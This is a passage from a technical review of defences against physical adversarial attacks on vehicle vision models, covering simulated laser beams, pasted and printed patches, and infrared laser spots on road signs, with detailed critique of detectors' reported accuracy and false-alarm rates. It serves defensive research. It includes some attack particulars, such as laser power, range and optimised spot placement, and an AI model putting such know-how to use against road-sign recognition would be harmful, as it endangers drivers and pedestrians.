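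As a defence without a detector, Duan and colleagues retrained the victim model on pictures with randomly drawn beams, which lowered the attack success rate from 95.1% to 77.2%. The attack also needed more queries, an average of 2,576 instead of 834. Accuracy on clean pictures rose slightly, from 78.19% to 78.40%. Laser Guard appears to stop far more attacks, but the results are not directly comparable. Duan and colleagues ran a new search against the retrained model, so the attack could adjust to the defence. Chi and Msahli do not mention a search against Laser Guard in their abstract.

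The detection rate of 70–75% is also hard to judge because Chi and Msahli do not give a false-alarm rate in the abstract. If Laser Guard flags one benign sign in 1,000, its detection rate is a strong result, but if it flags one in five, a simple brightness threshold might work as well.

The abstract also leaves out most of the details needed to rebuild the detector, including which filters Chi and Msahli use for beams and for spots, how they compute each region statistic and how they set the thresholds. It does not break down the benchmark by attack type or give the number of benign images. The 70–75% range could reflect a difference between beams and spots, between victim models or between test sets.

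Chi and Msahli do not explain in the abstract why Laser Guard works less well on street signs than on other objects. One possible reason is that signs resemble the perturbation it is meant to detect. They have large areas of a single strong colour, often with a reflective coating, so even a clean sign has high contrast between its parts and low variance within each. An animal or a piece of furniture usually has more texture, so a smooth band of light stands out against it. If this explanation is right, the more favourable figure of 80% is a poor guide to how well Laser Guard works on traffic signs.

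### Beams and spots with fixed settings

Solanki and colleagues begin with a simpler attack that fixes the settings in advance and uses the same light on every image. Searching for the best beam or spots takes many queries for each image, which is impractical against a passing car. The fixed beam appears as a bright streak and the fixed spots as neon-green circles. Both made object recognition less accurate and interfered with the vehicle's combination of camera and lidar data. Duan and colleagues' tests with fixed beams support the idea that an attacker can do without a search, though the attack succeeds less often.

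The detector can find obvious artefacts with basic image filters and colour analysis. For subtler ones, the team found that it needed geometric features, which describe a region's shape rather than its brightness or colour. The published summary does not list the exact features.

Circularity is a standard geometric feature, defined as 4πA/P², where A is the area of a region and P is the length of its outline. A circle has a circularity of 1, a square about 0.79, and a beam 20 pixels wide and 400 pixels long about 0.14. Circularity does not depend on brightness, so it could pick out a faint round spot that a brightness threshold would miss, if segmentation can still find the outline. Traffic lights, lamps and round signs are also circular, so a detector would have to combine circularity with other features to avoid flagging them.

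Solanki and colleagues report a detection accuracy of over 90% on a compact computer. Accuracy is the share of all test images, attacked and benign, that the detector classifies correctly. If a share s of the test images is attacked, then

accuracy = s × detection rate + (1 − s) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

One equation cannot determine two unknown rates, even when s is known. The table shows the extreme cases for an accuracy of exactly 90%.

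| Share of test images attacked | Detection rate if there are no false alarms | False-alarm rate if the detector catches every attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 67% | 85% | 30% |
| 90% | 89% | 100% |

The middle row would apply if the team had made one beam version and one spot version of every clean picture. In the bottom row, a detector that flags every image is 90% accurate. On a road where an attacker has tampered with one sign in 10,000, a detector that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate. If the test set was reasonably balanced, an accuracy of over 90% means that the detector can separate the two kinds of test image to some extent. That accuracy can't be used to rank the detector against Laser Guard, whose published figure is a detection rate.

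Fixed settings may also make the detector's task too easy. If the streak has the same colour, angle and position in every attacked image, a detector can do well by learning that particular streak. Splitting the photographs into training and test sets does not solve this, since the same streak appears in both. A stricter test would use beams and spots with colours, positions and sizes that were absent from training.

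### Whether the detectors recognise lasers

The evidence that simulated light is realistic is about how the victim model responds to it. Duan and colleagues pointed real lasers at a banana, a conch and a stop sign in front of a black background. The victim model's three most likely labels for these photographs were similar to those for the simulated versions. Results differed slightly for the 680-nanometre red pointer, whose beam spread more than the others and was harder for the phone camera to capture. Hu also found that simulated and photographed spots matched well. However, a victim model may give two pictures the same label even when their colours and variance differ enough to change a detector's decision.

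Duan and colleagues' program adds the same colour to every pixel, but how much real light a surface reflects depends on its paint. Red paint absorbs most green light, while white paint reflects it, so a real green spot would be dimmer on the red part of a stop sign than on the lettering, and some of the sign's pattern would remain visible in the green values. Laser light on a rough surface also has a grainy texture, called speckle, because the reflected waves interfere with one another. Both effects raise the variance, whereas Chi and Msahli's detector relies partly on low variance.

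A laser beam in clear air is almost invisible from the side. It appears as an uneven streak only if dust, mist or smoke scatters some of its light towards the camera. In clear air, a laser pointer aimed at a sign produces a spot instead of a band, unless the attacker adds a lens that spreads the beam into a line.

Exposure strongly affects how bright a laser spot appears in an image. A 5-milliwatt green pointer produces about 3 lumens, or roughly 38,000 lux on a spot one centimetre across. Direct sunlight provides about 100,000 lux, so in full sun the spot would be less than 50% brighter than the surface around it. A spot two centimetres across would be only about 10% brighter. The simulated beam at full intensity is far stronger than this. At night, the camera lengthens its exposure, and a strong green spot can saturate the red and blue sensors as well, leaving a white centre with a green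 rim. A filter for pure green would then mark the rim and miss the centre.

Strong light can also scatter inside the lens, adding haze or pale ghost images to the picture. This flare could help a detector by enlarging the affected area. But low sun and oncoming headlights also cause flare, so a threshold that relies on it may produce more false alarms.

Motion affects both the attack and the detector. If an attacker 15 metres from a sign moves their hand by half a degree, the spot shifts by 13 centimetres. It may then blur into a short streak or leave the part of the sign where the attack works. Duan and colleagues tried to allow for inexact aim by calculating a range of effective angles, but acknowledge that their method is still limited in moving scenes.

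Simulation can also leave traces that no camera would produce. Clipping sets the green values in the full-colour part of a pure green beam to exactly 255, while the red and blue values keep the original picture's detail. A program that searched for this combination could catch most simulated green beams with few false alarms, yet fail on photographs of real lasers. A detector that learns from examples is more likely to rely on such a trace than one with a few hand-made rules. Laser Guard misses at least a quarter of attacked street signs, which suggests that it does not rely on one.

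Duan, Mao and colleagues (2021) released their program as *Code and model for "Adversarial Laser Beam"*, so other teams can draw identical beams. Testing several detectors on the same simulation would not provide independent evidence that any of them works on real light. A more informative test would set the thresholds on simulated images and apply them unchanged to photographs of real signs lit by lasers. The benign photographs should show the same signs with sun glare, headlight reflections and wet surfaces. A large drop in the detection rate would mean the detector had mostly learned features of the simulation, and a rise in false alarms would mean it could not distinguish laser light from ordinary bright light.

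## Tests on adversarial patches pasted into images

Unlike a laser beam, a printed patch can hold almost any pattern, so a detector cannot search for one colour or shape. It has to rely on statistical properties that computed patterns tend to share, such as sharp contrasts or an unusually wide mix of brightness levels. Most evidence about these detectors comes from digital tests, in which researchers paste a computed patch into existing photographs.

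### How the tests score a defence

Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, a method for locating and removing patches, write a patched image as

X_adv = M ⊙ A(P, X, l, t) + (1 − M) ⊙ X

Here X is the clean photograph and P is the patch. The function A applies a transformation t, which scales or rotates the patch, and moves the patch to location l. The mask M is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The patch replaces the pixels beneath it and leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged. If the patch were photographed on a real street, scene lighting, lens blur and sensor noise would also change how it looks.

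Researchers usually run the victim model on the clean photographs, the patched ones, and the patched ones after the defence has treated them. Robust accuracy is the share of treated images that the model labels correctly. For object detectors, researchers instead use average precision, which combines the share of real objects that the model finds with the share of its reported objects that are real.

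Robust accuracy measures how often a defended model labels attacked images correctly, which is different from how often the defence detects an attack. In an invented example, a model labels 100 clean images correctly, and a patch makes it mislabel 80 of them. A defence marks a region in every patched image and blacks it out, which restores the correct label on 70 of the 80, so robust accuracy is 90%. The defence also marks and blacks out a region in 60 of the clean images, but most of these regions are background, so only two labels become wrong and clean accuracy is 98%. If every marked region counted as an alarm, the false-alarm rate would be 60%, which a reader could not work out from the two accuracies.

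The loss of accuracy on clean images gives a lower limit on the share of clean images in which the defence marks a region. If a defence alters only the regions it marks, it cannot change the label of an image in which it marks nothing. In the example, accuracy fell by two percentage points, so the defence marked a region in at least 2% of the clean images.

*SpaNN* (2025) shows a simple way to turn a repair method into a detector. The victim model labels the image before and after the repair, and the detector flags the image if the labels differ. In the example, this rule would flag two of the clean images and at least 70 of the patched ones. It requires running the victim model twice and, like VisionGuard, tests the model's behaviour instead of comparing a region statistic with a threshold.

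Some patch studies report a false-alarm rate. *Jujutsu* (2021) describes a defence that looks for patches in a saliency map, which shows the pixels that most influence the victim model's label. The defence detected over 97% of attacked images, with a false-alarm rate of 0.67%. At those rates, if one image in 10,000 contained a patch, about 1.4% of the alarms would be real.

### Sharp gradients

An early method looks for areas where brightness changes abruptly from pixel to pixel. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, observed that the patches of the time concentrated such changes in one place. Their method works as follows:

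1. It computes the gradient at each pixel, √((∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)²), where ∂x/∂a and ∂x/∂b are the rates at which brightness changes horizontally and vertically.
2. It rescales the gradients so that the smallest in the image becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. The rescaled value is g.
3. It divides the image into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels and averages g over each block.
4. It keeps g in blocks whose average exceeds 0.1 and sets it to zero everywhere else.
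5. It multiplies each pixel by 1 − λg, where λ controls the strength of the smoothing. Negative factors become zero.

With λ = 2.3, a pixel in a marked block keeps 54% of its brightness if g = 0.2 and turns black if g is above 0.43. In a two-step detector, the marked blocks would be the candidate region and the average gradient would be the region statistic, but Naseer and colleagues used both only to repair the image.

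The team tested the method on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet. The LaVAN attack places a small square of computed noise near the edge of the picture, where it is least likely to cover the main object. The table gives the victim model's accuracy for noise squares of different sizes. The median filter replaces every pixel in the image with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Digital watermarking uses a saliency map to choose which area to process.

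| Defence | No patch | 2% of image | 3% of image | 4% of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.61% | 11.00% | 2.79% | 0.78% |
| Median filter | 70.59% | 63.90% | 62.15% | 59.81% |
| Digital watermarking | 52.77% | 67.70% | 66.19% | 64.57% |
| Gradient smoothing, λ = 1.5 | 72.72% | 67.68% | 64.13% | 55.67% |
| Gradient smoothing, λ = 2.3 | 71.05% | 70.90% | 69.84% | 69.37% |

Gradient smoothing restored most of the lost accuracy, but so did the median filter, which has no step for locating the patch. Against the smallest square, the filter recovered almost 90% as much accuracy as gradient smoothing. Most of the accuracy recovered in this test is therefore not evidence that a method can locate a patch.

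The two rows for gradient smoothing also show that clean accuracy is a poor measure of false alarms. λ changes how strongly the method smooths the marked blocks but not which blocks it marks. Both versions therefore raise the same false alarms on clean images, yet one loses 2.89 percentage points of accuracy and the other 4.56. Smoothing can only change an image's label if the method marked a block in it, so the method marked blocks in at least 4.56% of the clean images. The real share is probably much higher, because most photographs contain some sharp detail and smoothing it rarely changes the label.

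If one marked block is enough to trigger an alarm, two design choices make false alarms likely. The method divides each 299 by 299 pixel photograph in this test into more than 800 overlapping blocks, and any of them could cause a false alarm. It also rescales gradients separately for each image, so the sharpest edge always has a value of 1. In a hazy photograph with no strong edges, this can push faint texture above the threshold.

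LaVAN is a poor model of a physical attack because, as Naseer and colleagues note, its noise stops working if it moves even slightly, so it would not survive the motion of a car. They also tested a larger patch that covered about 10% of the image and was designed to work from many positions and angles. They selected 1,000 patched images that the victim model had labelled "toaster" with at least 90% confidence. Gradient smoothing restored the correct label on 90.5% of them and the median filter on 49.1%, so finding the patch mattered more in this test.

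Later patches contain fewer abrupt changes. A generative network can produce a patch that resembles an ordinary picture, usually called a naturalistic patch. Jing and colleagues tested gradient smoothing on INRIA, a set of outdoor photographs of people. For a pasted square of noise, it raised one victim model's average precision from 3.84% to 96.06%. For one naturalistic patch, it raised average precision only from 60.70% to 61.34%. In one example they show, the method removed the edges of ordinary objects and left the patch in place.

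### High entropy

Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, used entropy instead of gradients. A small example shows what entropy responds to. In a window of 16 pixels that all have the same brightness, the entropy is 0 bits. If the window lies on a noise-like patch and every pixel has a different grey level, each level has a share of 1/16 and the entropy is

−16 × (1/16) × log₂(1/16) = 4 bits

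This is the maximum for 16 pixels. If the window shows leaves, with eight grey levels that occur once and four that occur twice, the entropy is 8 × (1/16) × 4 + 4 × (2/16) × 3 = 3.5 bits. A window of printed text might contain five black pixels, five white pixels and six edge pixels, each a different grey, which gives about 2.5 bits.

A threshold of 3 bits would mark the leaves as well as the patch. A threshold of 3.8 bits would not mark the leaves, but it would also miss a patch in which two pairs of pixels matched, since its entropy is 3.75 bits. A sticker that makes half the window black and half white has an entropy of only 1 bit, less than that of the text, even though its variance is as high as possible. Entropy depends only on how often each level occurs, not on how the pixels are arranged or how much the levels differ.

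Tarchoun and colleagues argue that patches should have high entropy because each must fool the victim model on many different images while staying within a small area, so the optimisation packs a lot of information into few pixels. They compared 50-by-50-pixel pieces of patches with pieces of ordinary photographs and found that the average entropy of the patches was at least about 30% higher. They also tracked the entropy of a patch during optimisation. The patch started as a uniform square, but its entropy quickly passed the average for natural images and approached that of random noise.

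The two distributions overlapped slightly because natural images vary so much. The team describes clear sky as low in entropy and forests and urban scenes as very high. Jedi deals with this in several steps:

1. It slides a window across the image and records the entropy at each position.
2. It keeps the positions where the entropy exceeds a threshold.
3. It removes small, scattered clusters, which usually come from the edges of ordinary objects.
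4. An autoencoder, in this case a small neural network with one hidden layer, completes the remaining clusters into the likely shape of a patch.
5. An inpainting program fills this shape with values from the surrounding pixels, working from the edge inwards.

The threshold is

thr = μ + (w_tolerance + w_image) σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy in clean images of the expected kind. The designer chooses w_tolerance according to how many false alarms are acceptable, and w_image adjusts the threshold to the entropy of the current image. A fixed number of standard deviations would give the same kind of limit as a z-score, but the team found that no fixed threshold suited the variety of outdoor scenes. If the adjustment raises the threshold in a busy scene, it prevents some false alarms on leaves but makes a patch in front of a tree harder to find.

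The table gives the victim models' accuracy or average precision in the main tests. Pascal VOC is a set of everyday photographs, and CASIA shows people indoors.

| Image set | Clean | With patch | After Jedi | Share of the loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.10% | 39.26% | 64.34% | 72% |
| Pascal VOC | 72.17% | 26.94% | 66.40% | 87% |
| CASIA (indoor) | 91.47% | 39.60% | 88.21% | 94% |
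| INRIA (outdoor) | 53.22% | 12.17% | 28.03% | 39% |

Jedi restored far less of the loss outdoors than indoors. Busy backgrounds could explain this if they hide the patch or get masked by mistake, but the two datasets also differ in other ways. The outdoor figure, from INRIA, is more relevant to a vehicle camera.

Tarchoun and colleagues also measured how often Jedi's mask matched the patch, counting a match when the overlap was more than half of their combined area. The mask matched 87.2% of patches on ImageNet, 90.7% on Pascal VOC and 93.5% on CASIA. It matched only 38.8% of naturalistic patches on INRIA, compared with 73.1% for gradient smoothing. The paper's conclusion gives a range of 85.3% to 93.5%, which excludes the 38.8% result.

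In average precision, however, Jedi recovered about as much with naturalistic patches as with ordinary ones, and the team concluded that even natural-looking patches need high entropy. The localisation figure makes that conclusion less certain. An attacker can also deliberately limit a patch's entropy, though in the team's test this removed most of the patch's effect.

None of these scores measures Jedi's false-alarm rate, which is how often it marks a region in a clean image. The closest is the rate of lost predictions, which was 2.77% on ImageNet, but it covers only images that contain a patch. It counts the cases where the patch had failed to fool the victim model and the defence changed the model's correct label to a wrong one.

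### Regions that do not match their surroundings

A forest has high entropy everywhere, so a patch in front of it may not stand out. Jing and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with PAD, which compares the content and image quality of each part of the image with those of its surroundings. They expect a patch to differ in content because an attacker computes it separately from the scene, and in image quality because it comes from a different source.

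For content, it slides a window over the image and computes the mutual information between the window and each of its neighbours above, below, left and right. Mutual information measures how much knowing one region reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

H(A) is the entropy of region A, and H(A|B) is the entropy that remains once region B is known. PAD averages the four results to get a score for the window.

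For quality, PAD compresses the whole image again as a JPEG and measures how much each pixel changes:

D(x, y) = (1/c) Σᵢ [ f(x, y, i) − f_Q(x, y, i) ]²

The sum runs over the c colour channels, f is the original value, and f_Q is the value after recompression at quality Q. If Q is close to the quality at which the photograph was first saved, recompression changes the photograph little but changes a pasted patch of a different quality more.

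The remaining steps turn the two maps into a mask:

1. PAD rescales both maps to the range from 0 to 255 and averages them with equal weights.
2. It keeps the highest fifth of the values in the combined map.
3. It removes isolated dots and fills small gaps.
4. The Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation network, divides the image into regions with exact outlines.
5. PAD blacks out every region in which the marked pixels cover more than half of the area.

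By the paper's argument, a patch shares little information with its surroundings, so its mutual information score should be low. PAD nevertheless keeps the highest scores, and the main text does not explain why.

A likely explanation is the way a program estimates mutual information. Suppose two neighbouring 16-pixel windows, A and B, each contain 16 different grey levels, and the program pairs their pixels by position. Each level in B then occurs once, paired with a single level in A, so B predicts A perfectly within this small sample. H(A|B) is zero and the mutual information is 4 bits, even if the contents are unrelated. Two flat windows score 0 bits. Larger windows reduce this distortion but do not remove it, because there are 65,536 possible pairs of grey levels, far more than the number of pixels in a window of practical size. Unless the program first merges similar levels, the score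 will tend to be high wherever entropy is high. In that case, PAD may work more like Jedi than its description suggests.

Jing and colleagues tested PAD and other defences on the 288 INRIA test photographs. They also measured localisation, counting a patch as located if the defence's mask covered at least half of it. The table shows some of the results for one victim model, Faster R-CNN, whose average precision on the clean photographs was 96.13%.

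| Patch | Average precision, no defence | Average precision, Jedi | Patches located, Jedi | Average precision, PAD | Patches located, PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 75 × 75 pixels | 52.52% | 94.15% | 9.38% | 96.36% | 100% |
| Noise, 100 × 100 pixels | 3.84% | 94.20% | 40.63% | 96.26% | 100% |
| Printable ("Upper") | 49.99% | 54.45% | 33.95% | 88.95% | 64.51% |
| Natural-looking (P1) | 60.70% | 60.70% | 27.30% | 68.40% | 31.16% |
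| Natural-looking (P5) | 72.23% | 68.22% | 34.62% | 89.21% | 74.57% |

In the first row, Jedi located only 27 of the 288 patches, yet average precision rose almost to its clean level. Covering a small part of a patch may be enough to disrupt it. Jedi's other processing may also help. Jing and colleagues tested Jedi on photographs of printed patches and found that it failed to locate the patches and reduced the attack success rate only because its autoencoder resized the image. In the last row, Jedi located about a third of the patches and average precision fell below the undefended level, probably because the mask covered parts of people.

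Jing and colleagues ran PAD with the same settings throughout but adjusted Jedi's parameters for some patches because the defaults worked less well. Another team might therefore get better results with Jedi.

PAD's results also support using explicit rules over a network trained on known patches. SAC, a segmentation defence trained only on noise-like patches, located every noise patch, but for five of the six natural-looking designs it located no more than 1.33% of the patches.

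On clean photographs, PAD changed average precision by between −0.34 and +0.45 percentage points for three victim models. This suggests that it rarely blacks out a person, but it may black out background more often. The threshold cannot prevent this, because it keeps a fifth of the map in every image. Jing and colleagues explain that the pixels it keeps in clean images are usually scattered, so the clean-up step removes them. If PAD were used to raise an alarm, the useful region statistic would be the area left after this step, with a threshold set from benign images.

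The image-quality comparison may rely on differences in quality created by pasting the patch into the image. In a test with another victim model, the quality map alone gave higher average precision than the mutual-information map alone for four of five patches, and nearly the same for the fifth. A camera that photographs a printed patch compresses the patch and the scene together, which removes much of the difference in quality. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that the quality map is weaker for physical patches and report that mutual information works better on them. Simulated lasers pose a similar problem, because clipping can leave traces that no camera would produce.

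They also tested PAD on APRICOT, a public set of 1,011 photographs of printed patches in real indoor and outdoor scenes. The patches were meant to make a victim model report objects that did not exist. On the subset they used, the attack success rate with PAD was 2.27%. SAC, which was trained on images from APRICOT, had a rate only 0.1 percentage points lower. Photographs of printed patches provide better evidence than images with pasted patches, but every APRICOT photograph contains a patch, so the test cannot measure false alarms on images without one.

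### Outlying fragments

Another approach leaves open which property makes a patch unusual. Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and colleagues (2023), in *ODDR* (outlier detection and dimension reduction), treat small pieces of an image as data points and look for the ones least like the rest. The method has the following steps:

1. It cuts the image into overlapping squares of 20 by 20 pixels, placed 10 pixels apart. Each square becomes a list of 1,200 numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel.
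2. An isolation forest gives every square an outlier score.
3. The method marks the 15–20% of squares with the highest scores.
4. It looks for clusters of overlapping marked squares, with a minimum of 20 to 30 squares per cluster.
5. It places a square mask over the centre of each cluster and reduces the information inside the mask.

An isolation forest is a collection of random decision trees. Each tree picks one of the 1,200 numbers at random, splits the squares at a random value of that number, and repeats this until each square is alone or the tree reaches its maximum depth. An unusual square tends to end up alone after few splits. If h(x) is the number of splits for square x and E[h(x)] is its average over all the trees, the score is

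s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n)), with c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

Here n is the number of squares, and H(n − 1) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1). The quantity c(n) is the expected number of splits for an ordinary square, which is about 8.4 for 100 squares. A square that needs 8.4 splits scores 0.5, and one that needs four scores 0.72.

ODDR weakens the patch with singular value decomposition, which writes the pixel values inside the mask as a sum of simple patterns ranked by importance. It keeps only the most important patterns, up to 70–85% of the total. This removes much of a noisy patch's detail but barely changes a plain surface, which needs only a few patterns. A misplaced mask therefore does less harm than a black square would.

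This gentle repair is useful because ODDR acts on nearly every image. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, yields 441 squares, and ODDR marks between 66 and 88 of them whether or not the picture contains a patch. Only the search for clusters can prevent the repair of a benign image, but neighbouring squares often have similar scores because they share half of their pixels, so benign images can contain clusters too. Scores near 1 are suspicious and scores near 0.5 are ordinary, but ODDR uses only their ranking. A designer who wanted an alarm could compare the highest score in an image with a threshold from benign images.

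On ImageNet, a patch reduced the accuracy of ResNet-152, a large classifier, from 81.2% to 39.3%, and ODDR restored it to 79.1%. Against LaVAN, ODDR raised accuracy from 10.1% to 74.1%. ODDR also worked with other kinds of models. On KITTI, a dataset of road scenes, a patch distorted a model's distance estimates, and ODDR reduced the mean error from 0.59 to 0.11 on the paper's scale.

In a separate comparison, dimension reduction without outlier detection raised ResNet-152's accuracy from 39.3% to 66.2%. Adding outlier detection raised it by another 13 points, which suggests that about a third of the full improvement depends on finding the patch. These figures are favourable because the team reports results for the best values of the main settings. If it chose those values using the test images, accuracy would probably be lower on new images.

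ODDR comes closer than Jedi to clean accuracy, but the gap between the methods is smaller than the headline figures imply. The conference version of *ODDR* (Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) compares 79.1% for ODDR with 64.34% for Jedi. Tarchoun and colleagues obtained the Jedi figure with the smaller ResNet-50, and it is 9.8 points below the network's clean accuracy of 74.10% in their test. With ResNet-50, ODDR achieved 75.6%, 2.8 points below a clean accuracy of 78.4%.

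The comparison on INRIA is even less reliable. ODDR's average precision there is 82.14% and Jedi's is 28.03%, but much of the difference may come from the victim models. The Jedi figure matches the one in Tarchoun and colleagues' paper, where the victim model achieved only 53.22% on clean photographs, while the victim model in the ODDR test achieved 96.42%. Measured by the share of successful attacks reversed, ODDR scored 43.86% and Jedi 42%. Against naturalistic patches on INRIA, ODDR reversed 47% of attacks and Jedi 51%.

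### A segmentation detector for driving

*Image Segmentation Framework for Detecting Adversarial Attacks for Autonomous Driving Cars* (2025) describes a method that, unlike these repair methods, explicitly flags attacked images. A U-Net, a type of segmentation network, outlines the main object in the image. A one-class support vector machine, which learns the boundary of normal data from clean examples only, flags the image if the outline looks abnormal. Otherwise, k-means clustering reduces the object to 35% of the number of grey tones in the image. A second classifier, the verifier, labels this simplified picture and its negative, and the detector flags the image unless both labels match the victim model's. The tests covered handwritten digits, small everyday pictures and eight types of German speed-limit sign, with eleven attack configurations. All eleven edited the pixel values of image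 files, so none was physical. The overall detection rate exceeded 96%, but each attack had only 96 sign images, and the team had manually removed noisy and unreadable signs, which are the most likely to cause false alarms on a road. On the everyday pictures, the victim model was 94.84% accurate and the verifier 83.95%. If both figures apply to the same clean pictures, the two models disagree on at least 10.9% of them, and each disagreement causes a false alarm.

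### Matching the statistic to the perturbation

The four repair methods depend on different visual properties, all of which occur in ordinary street scenes. The table lists likely sources of false alarms for each method, inferred from how the method computes its statistic.

| Method | Property it looks for | Benign content with the same property | How it sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient smoothing | Many sharp brightness changes close together | Fences, branches, lettering | Fixed, after rescaling each image |
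| Jedi | A wide mix of brightness levels | Foliage, crowded streets | From clean images, adjusted to each image |
| PAD | Content and image quality unlike the surroundings | Posters, harmless stickers | Highest fifth of each image |
| ODDR | Fragments unlike the rest of the image | A single bright sign, a lamp | Highest 15–20% of each image |

Traffic signs are a difficult case for ODDR because they are designed to stand out. In a picture of a red sign against trees, the most unusual fragments may well belong to the sign. Cropping the picture to the sign would help, but a harmless sticker on the sign would then be the outlier.

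Researchers could measure this kind of error with little extra work by also pasting in harmless pictures, such as logos and pieces of other photographs, at the same sizes and positions as the adversarial patches. A detector that flags both equally often is responding to pasting or unusual content, and would have a high false-alarm rate on signs with stickers. If the thresholds were set using the harmless pictures, the detection rate on adversarial patches would show how much the statistic responds to the adversarial pattern itself.

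Laser light does not fit the assumption that a perturbation has high entropy. When a strong green beam raises 16 different green values to the maximum of 255, the entropy of those values falls from 4 bits to 0. A search for high entropy would rank the lit area below the clean surface next to it. Gradient smoothing would respond to the edge of a laser spot but not to its smooth interior, and the mutual information between two uniform windows is zero. ODDR might mark the spot if its colour were rare in the image, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested it only on patches.

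Reversing the entropy test to flag low-entropy regions would catch a saturated spot, but it would also flag clear sky and the plain surface of a clean sign. A vehicle that has to detect both lasers and patches therefore needs at least two statistics, each with its own threshold. If either can trigger an alarm, both thresholds have to be stricter to keep the combined false-alarm rate down, which lowers the detection rate for both attacks.

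## Tests with real cameras, parked and driving

Three teams have tested detectors on real recordings of infrared attacks on road signs. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) used a laser in *Invisible Reflections*, Zimmer and colleagues used a lamp, and Kühr and colleagues used rotating light-emitting diodes (LEDs). Each team built an attack, then a detector for that attack.

### A laser spot on the sign

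Sato and colleagues aimed a 780-nanometre laser at a sign and filmed it with cameras that had no infrared filter. Lenses spread the beam into a circle on the sign. Because the attacker aims at the sign instead of the car, the laser can stay fixed at the roadside. In one test, the attack still worked from 25 metres away at 26 milliwatts.

The laser spot has to land in the right place. When the team put it at random positions on a stop sign, it fooled one of four victim models 20% of the time and never fooled the other three. They then photographed the sign with and without the laser, added the difference to clean pictures, and had a program search for the best size, power and position. With these settings, the real laser fooled all four models every time in indoor tests.

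The team drove towards the sign outdoors from 12 metres away at 5, 8 and 13 km/h, by day and by night. With the main camera, the attack misled the classifiers on 80% to 100% of the frames of a stop sign and at least 99% of the frames of a speed-limit sign. In the parked outdoor tests, the spot covered 7% to 17% of the sign.

On the rough surface of a sign, the laser spot has the grainy texture called speckle. Laser light is coherent, which means that its waves keep a fixed relation to one another, but waves from neighbouring points on the sign travel slightly different distances to the camera. If two waves of equal intensity I₀ arrive with a phase difference φ, their combined intensity is

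I = 2I₀ (1 + cos φ)

This is 4I₀ when the waves are in step and zero when they are exactly out of step. φ varies randomly across the spot, which produces the bright and dark grains. Under an ordinary lamp, φ changes so fast that the camera records only the average, 2I₀, so the surface looks evenly lit.

### Measuring speckle

Sato and colleagues' detector combines this grain with the false colour that infrared light has in the camera's image:

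1. A sign detector finds the sign and crops it out of the frame.
2. A colour mask keeps the pixels whose colour matches infrared light. With the main camera, this was a range of oranges in bright surroundings and a range of purples in dim ones.
3. A Gaussian filter smooths the image, which separates gradual changes in brightness from abrupt ones, and the detector keeps the areas with abrupt changes.
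4. The detector flags the image if more than 1% of the extracted region has abrupt changes.

The third step measures how much smoothing changes a pixel's brightness, which can be shown with invented rows of five pixels. A simple smoothing filter gives the middle pixel half of the weight and each of its immediate neighbours a quarter. In speckle with values of 90, 210, 80, 220 and 100, the filter changes the middle pixel from 80 to 147.5, a large difference of 67.5. In a gentle shadow with values of 140, 145, 150, 155 and 160, the middle pixel stays at 150, so the difference is zero. At the edge of a letter, with values of 60, 60, 60, 200 and 200, the difference is 35. Lettering therefore also produces abrupt changes, and the detector relies on the colour mask to exclude it.

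The team tested the detector on randomly selected images from the outdoor recordings, half of them benign and half attacked. The table shows the team's percentages and the counts calculated from them.

| Recordings | Attacked images flagged | Benign images flagged | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 72 of 75 | 2 of 75 | 96% | 2.7% |
| Night | 69 of 75 | 5 of 75 | 92% | 6.7% |

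The abstract's claim that the method can detect 96% of attacks therefore applies only to daytime. The paper's introduction pairs this figure with the night-time false-alarm rate of 6.7%, although the two come from different sets of images. Over all 300 images, the detection rate was 94% and the false-alarm rate was 4.7%. The conference slides by Sato and colleagues give the daytime detection rate as 98%, but no whole number of images out of 75 gives that percentage.

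The false-alarm rates are uncertain because there are so few benign images. At the one-sided 95% confidence level, two false alarms in 75 are compatible with a true rate of up to 8.2%, and five in 75 with up to 13.5%. Even these limits assume the images are independent, but many probably show the same signs on the same day.

Sato and colleagues call the test a proof of concept. They measured the colour ranges in their outdoor experiments with the same camera, and they don't mention using separate images to choose the settings. The same laser spot had a different colour in each of the four cameras they used for the attack, so a carmaker would have to measure new ranges for each sensor. The test also covered only stop signs and speed-limit signs. American roadworks signs are orange, so the daytime colour mask might keep most of the sign, and the lettering might supply the abrupt changes that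 the test detects.

### Why a certified patch defence failed on signs

The laser spot changes only part of the sign, so a defence against patches should in principle work against it. Sato and colleagues tested PatchCleanser, a certified defence, meaning one with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the label. PatchCleanser masks different parts of the image and classifies each masked version. If the mask is larger than the patch, at least one position hides the patch completely. To certify a label, PatchCleanser applies two masks at once and checks that the classifier gives the same label for every pair of positions.

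Masking works for everyday photographs because a dog with one leg hidden still looks like a dog, but a speed-limit sign with one digit hidden may look like a different sign. In one of the team's examples, the classifier labelled all 36 masked versions of a stop sign as "yield". Because the versions agreed, the defence certified the wrong label.

The team simulated 20 attacks on each combination of sign and victim model, using a laser spot about 10 pixels wide. The table shows how often PatchCleanser certified a wrong label, averaged over four of these combinations.

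| Mask width | Benign images | Simulated attacks | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 13% | 54% | 33.5% |
| 12 pixels | 29% | 71% | 50% |

The paper's headline figure of at least 33.5% is the lower of the two averages. It combines benign and attacked images and comes from a mask too narrow to cover the spot. The 12-pixel mask was wide enough, but it hid more of the sign and caused more errors. The benign percentages for individual combinations are all multiples of one-fourteenth, so each probably comes from only 14 images.

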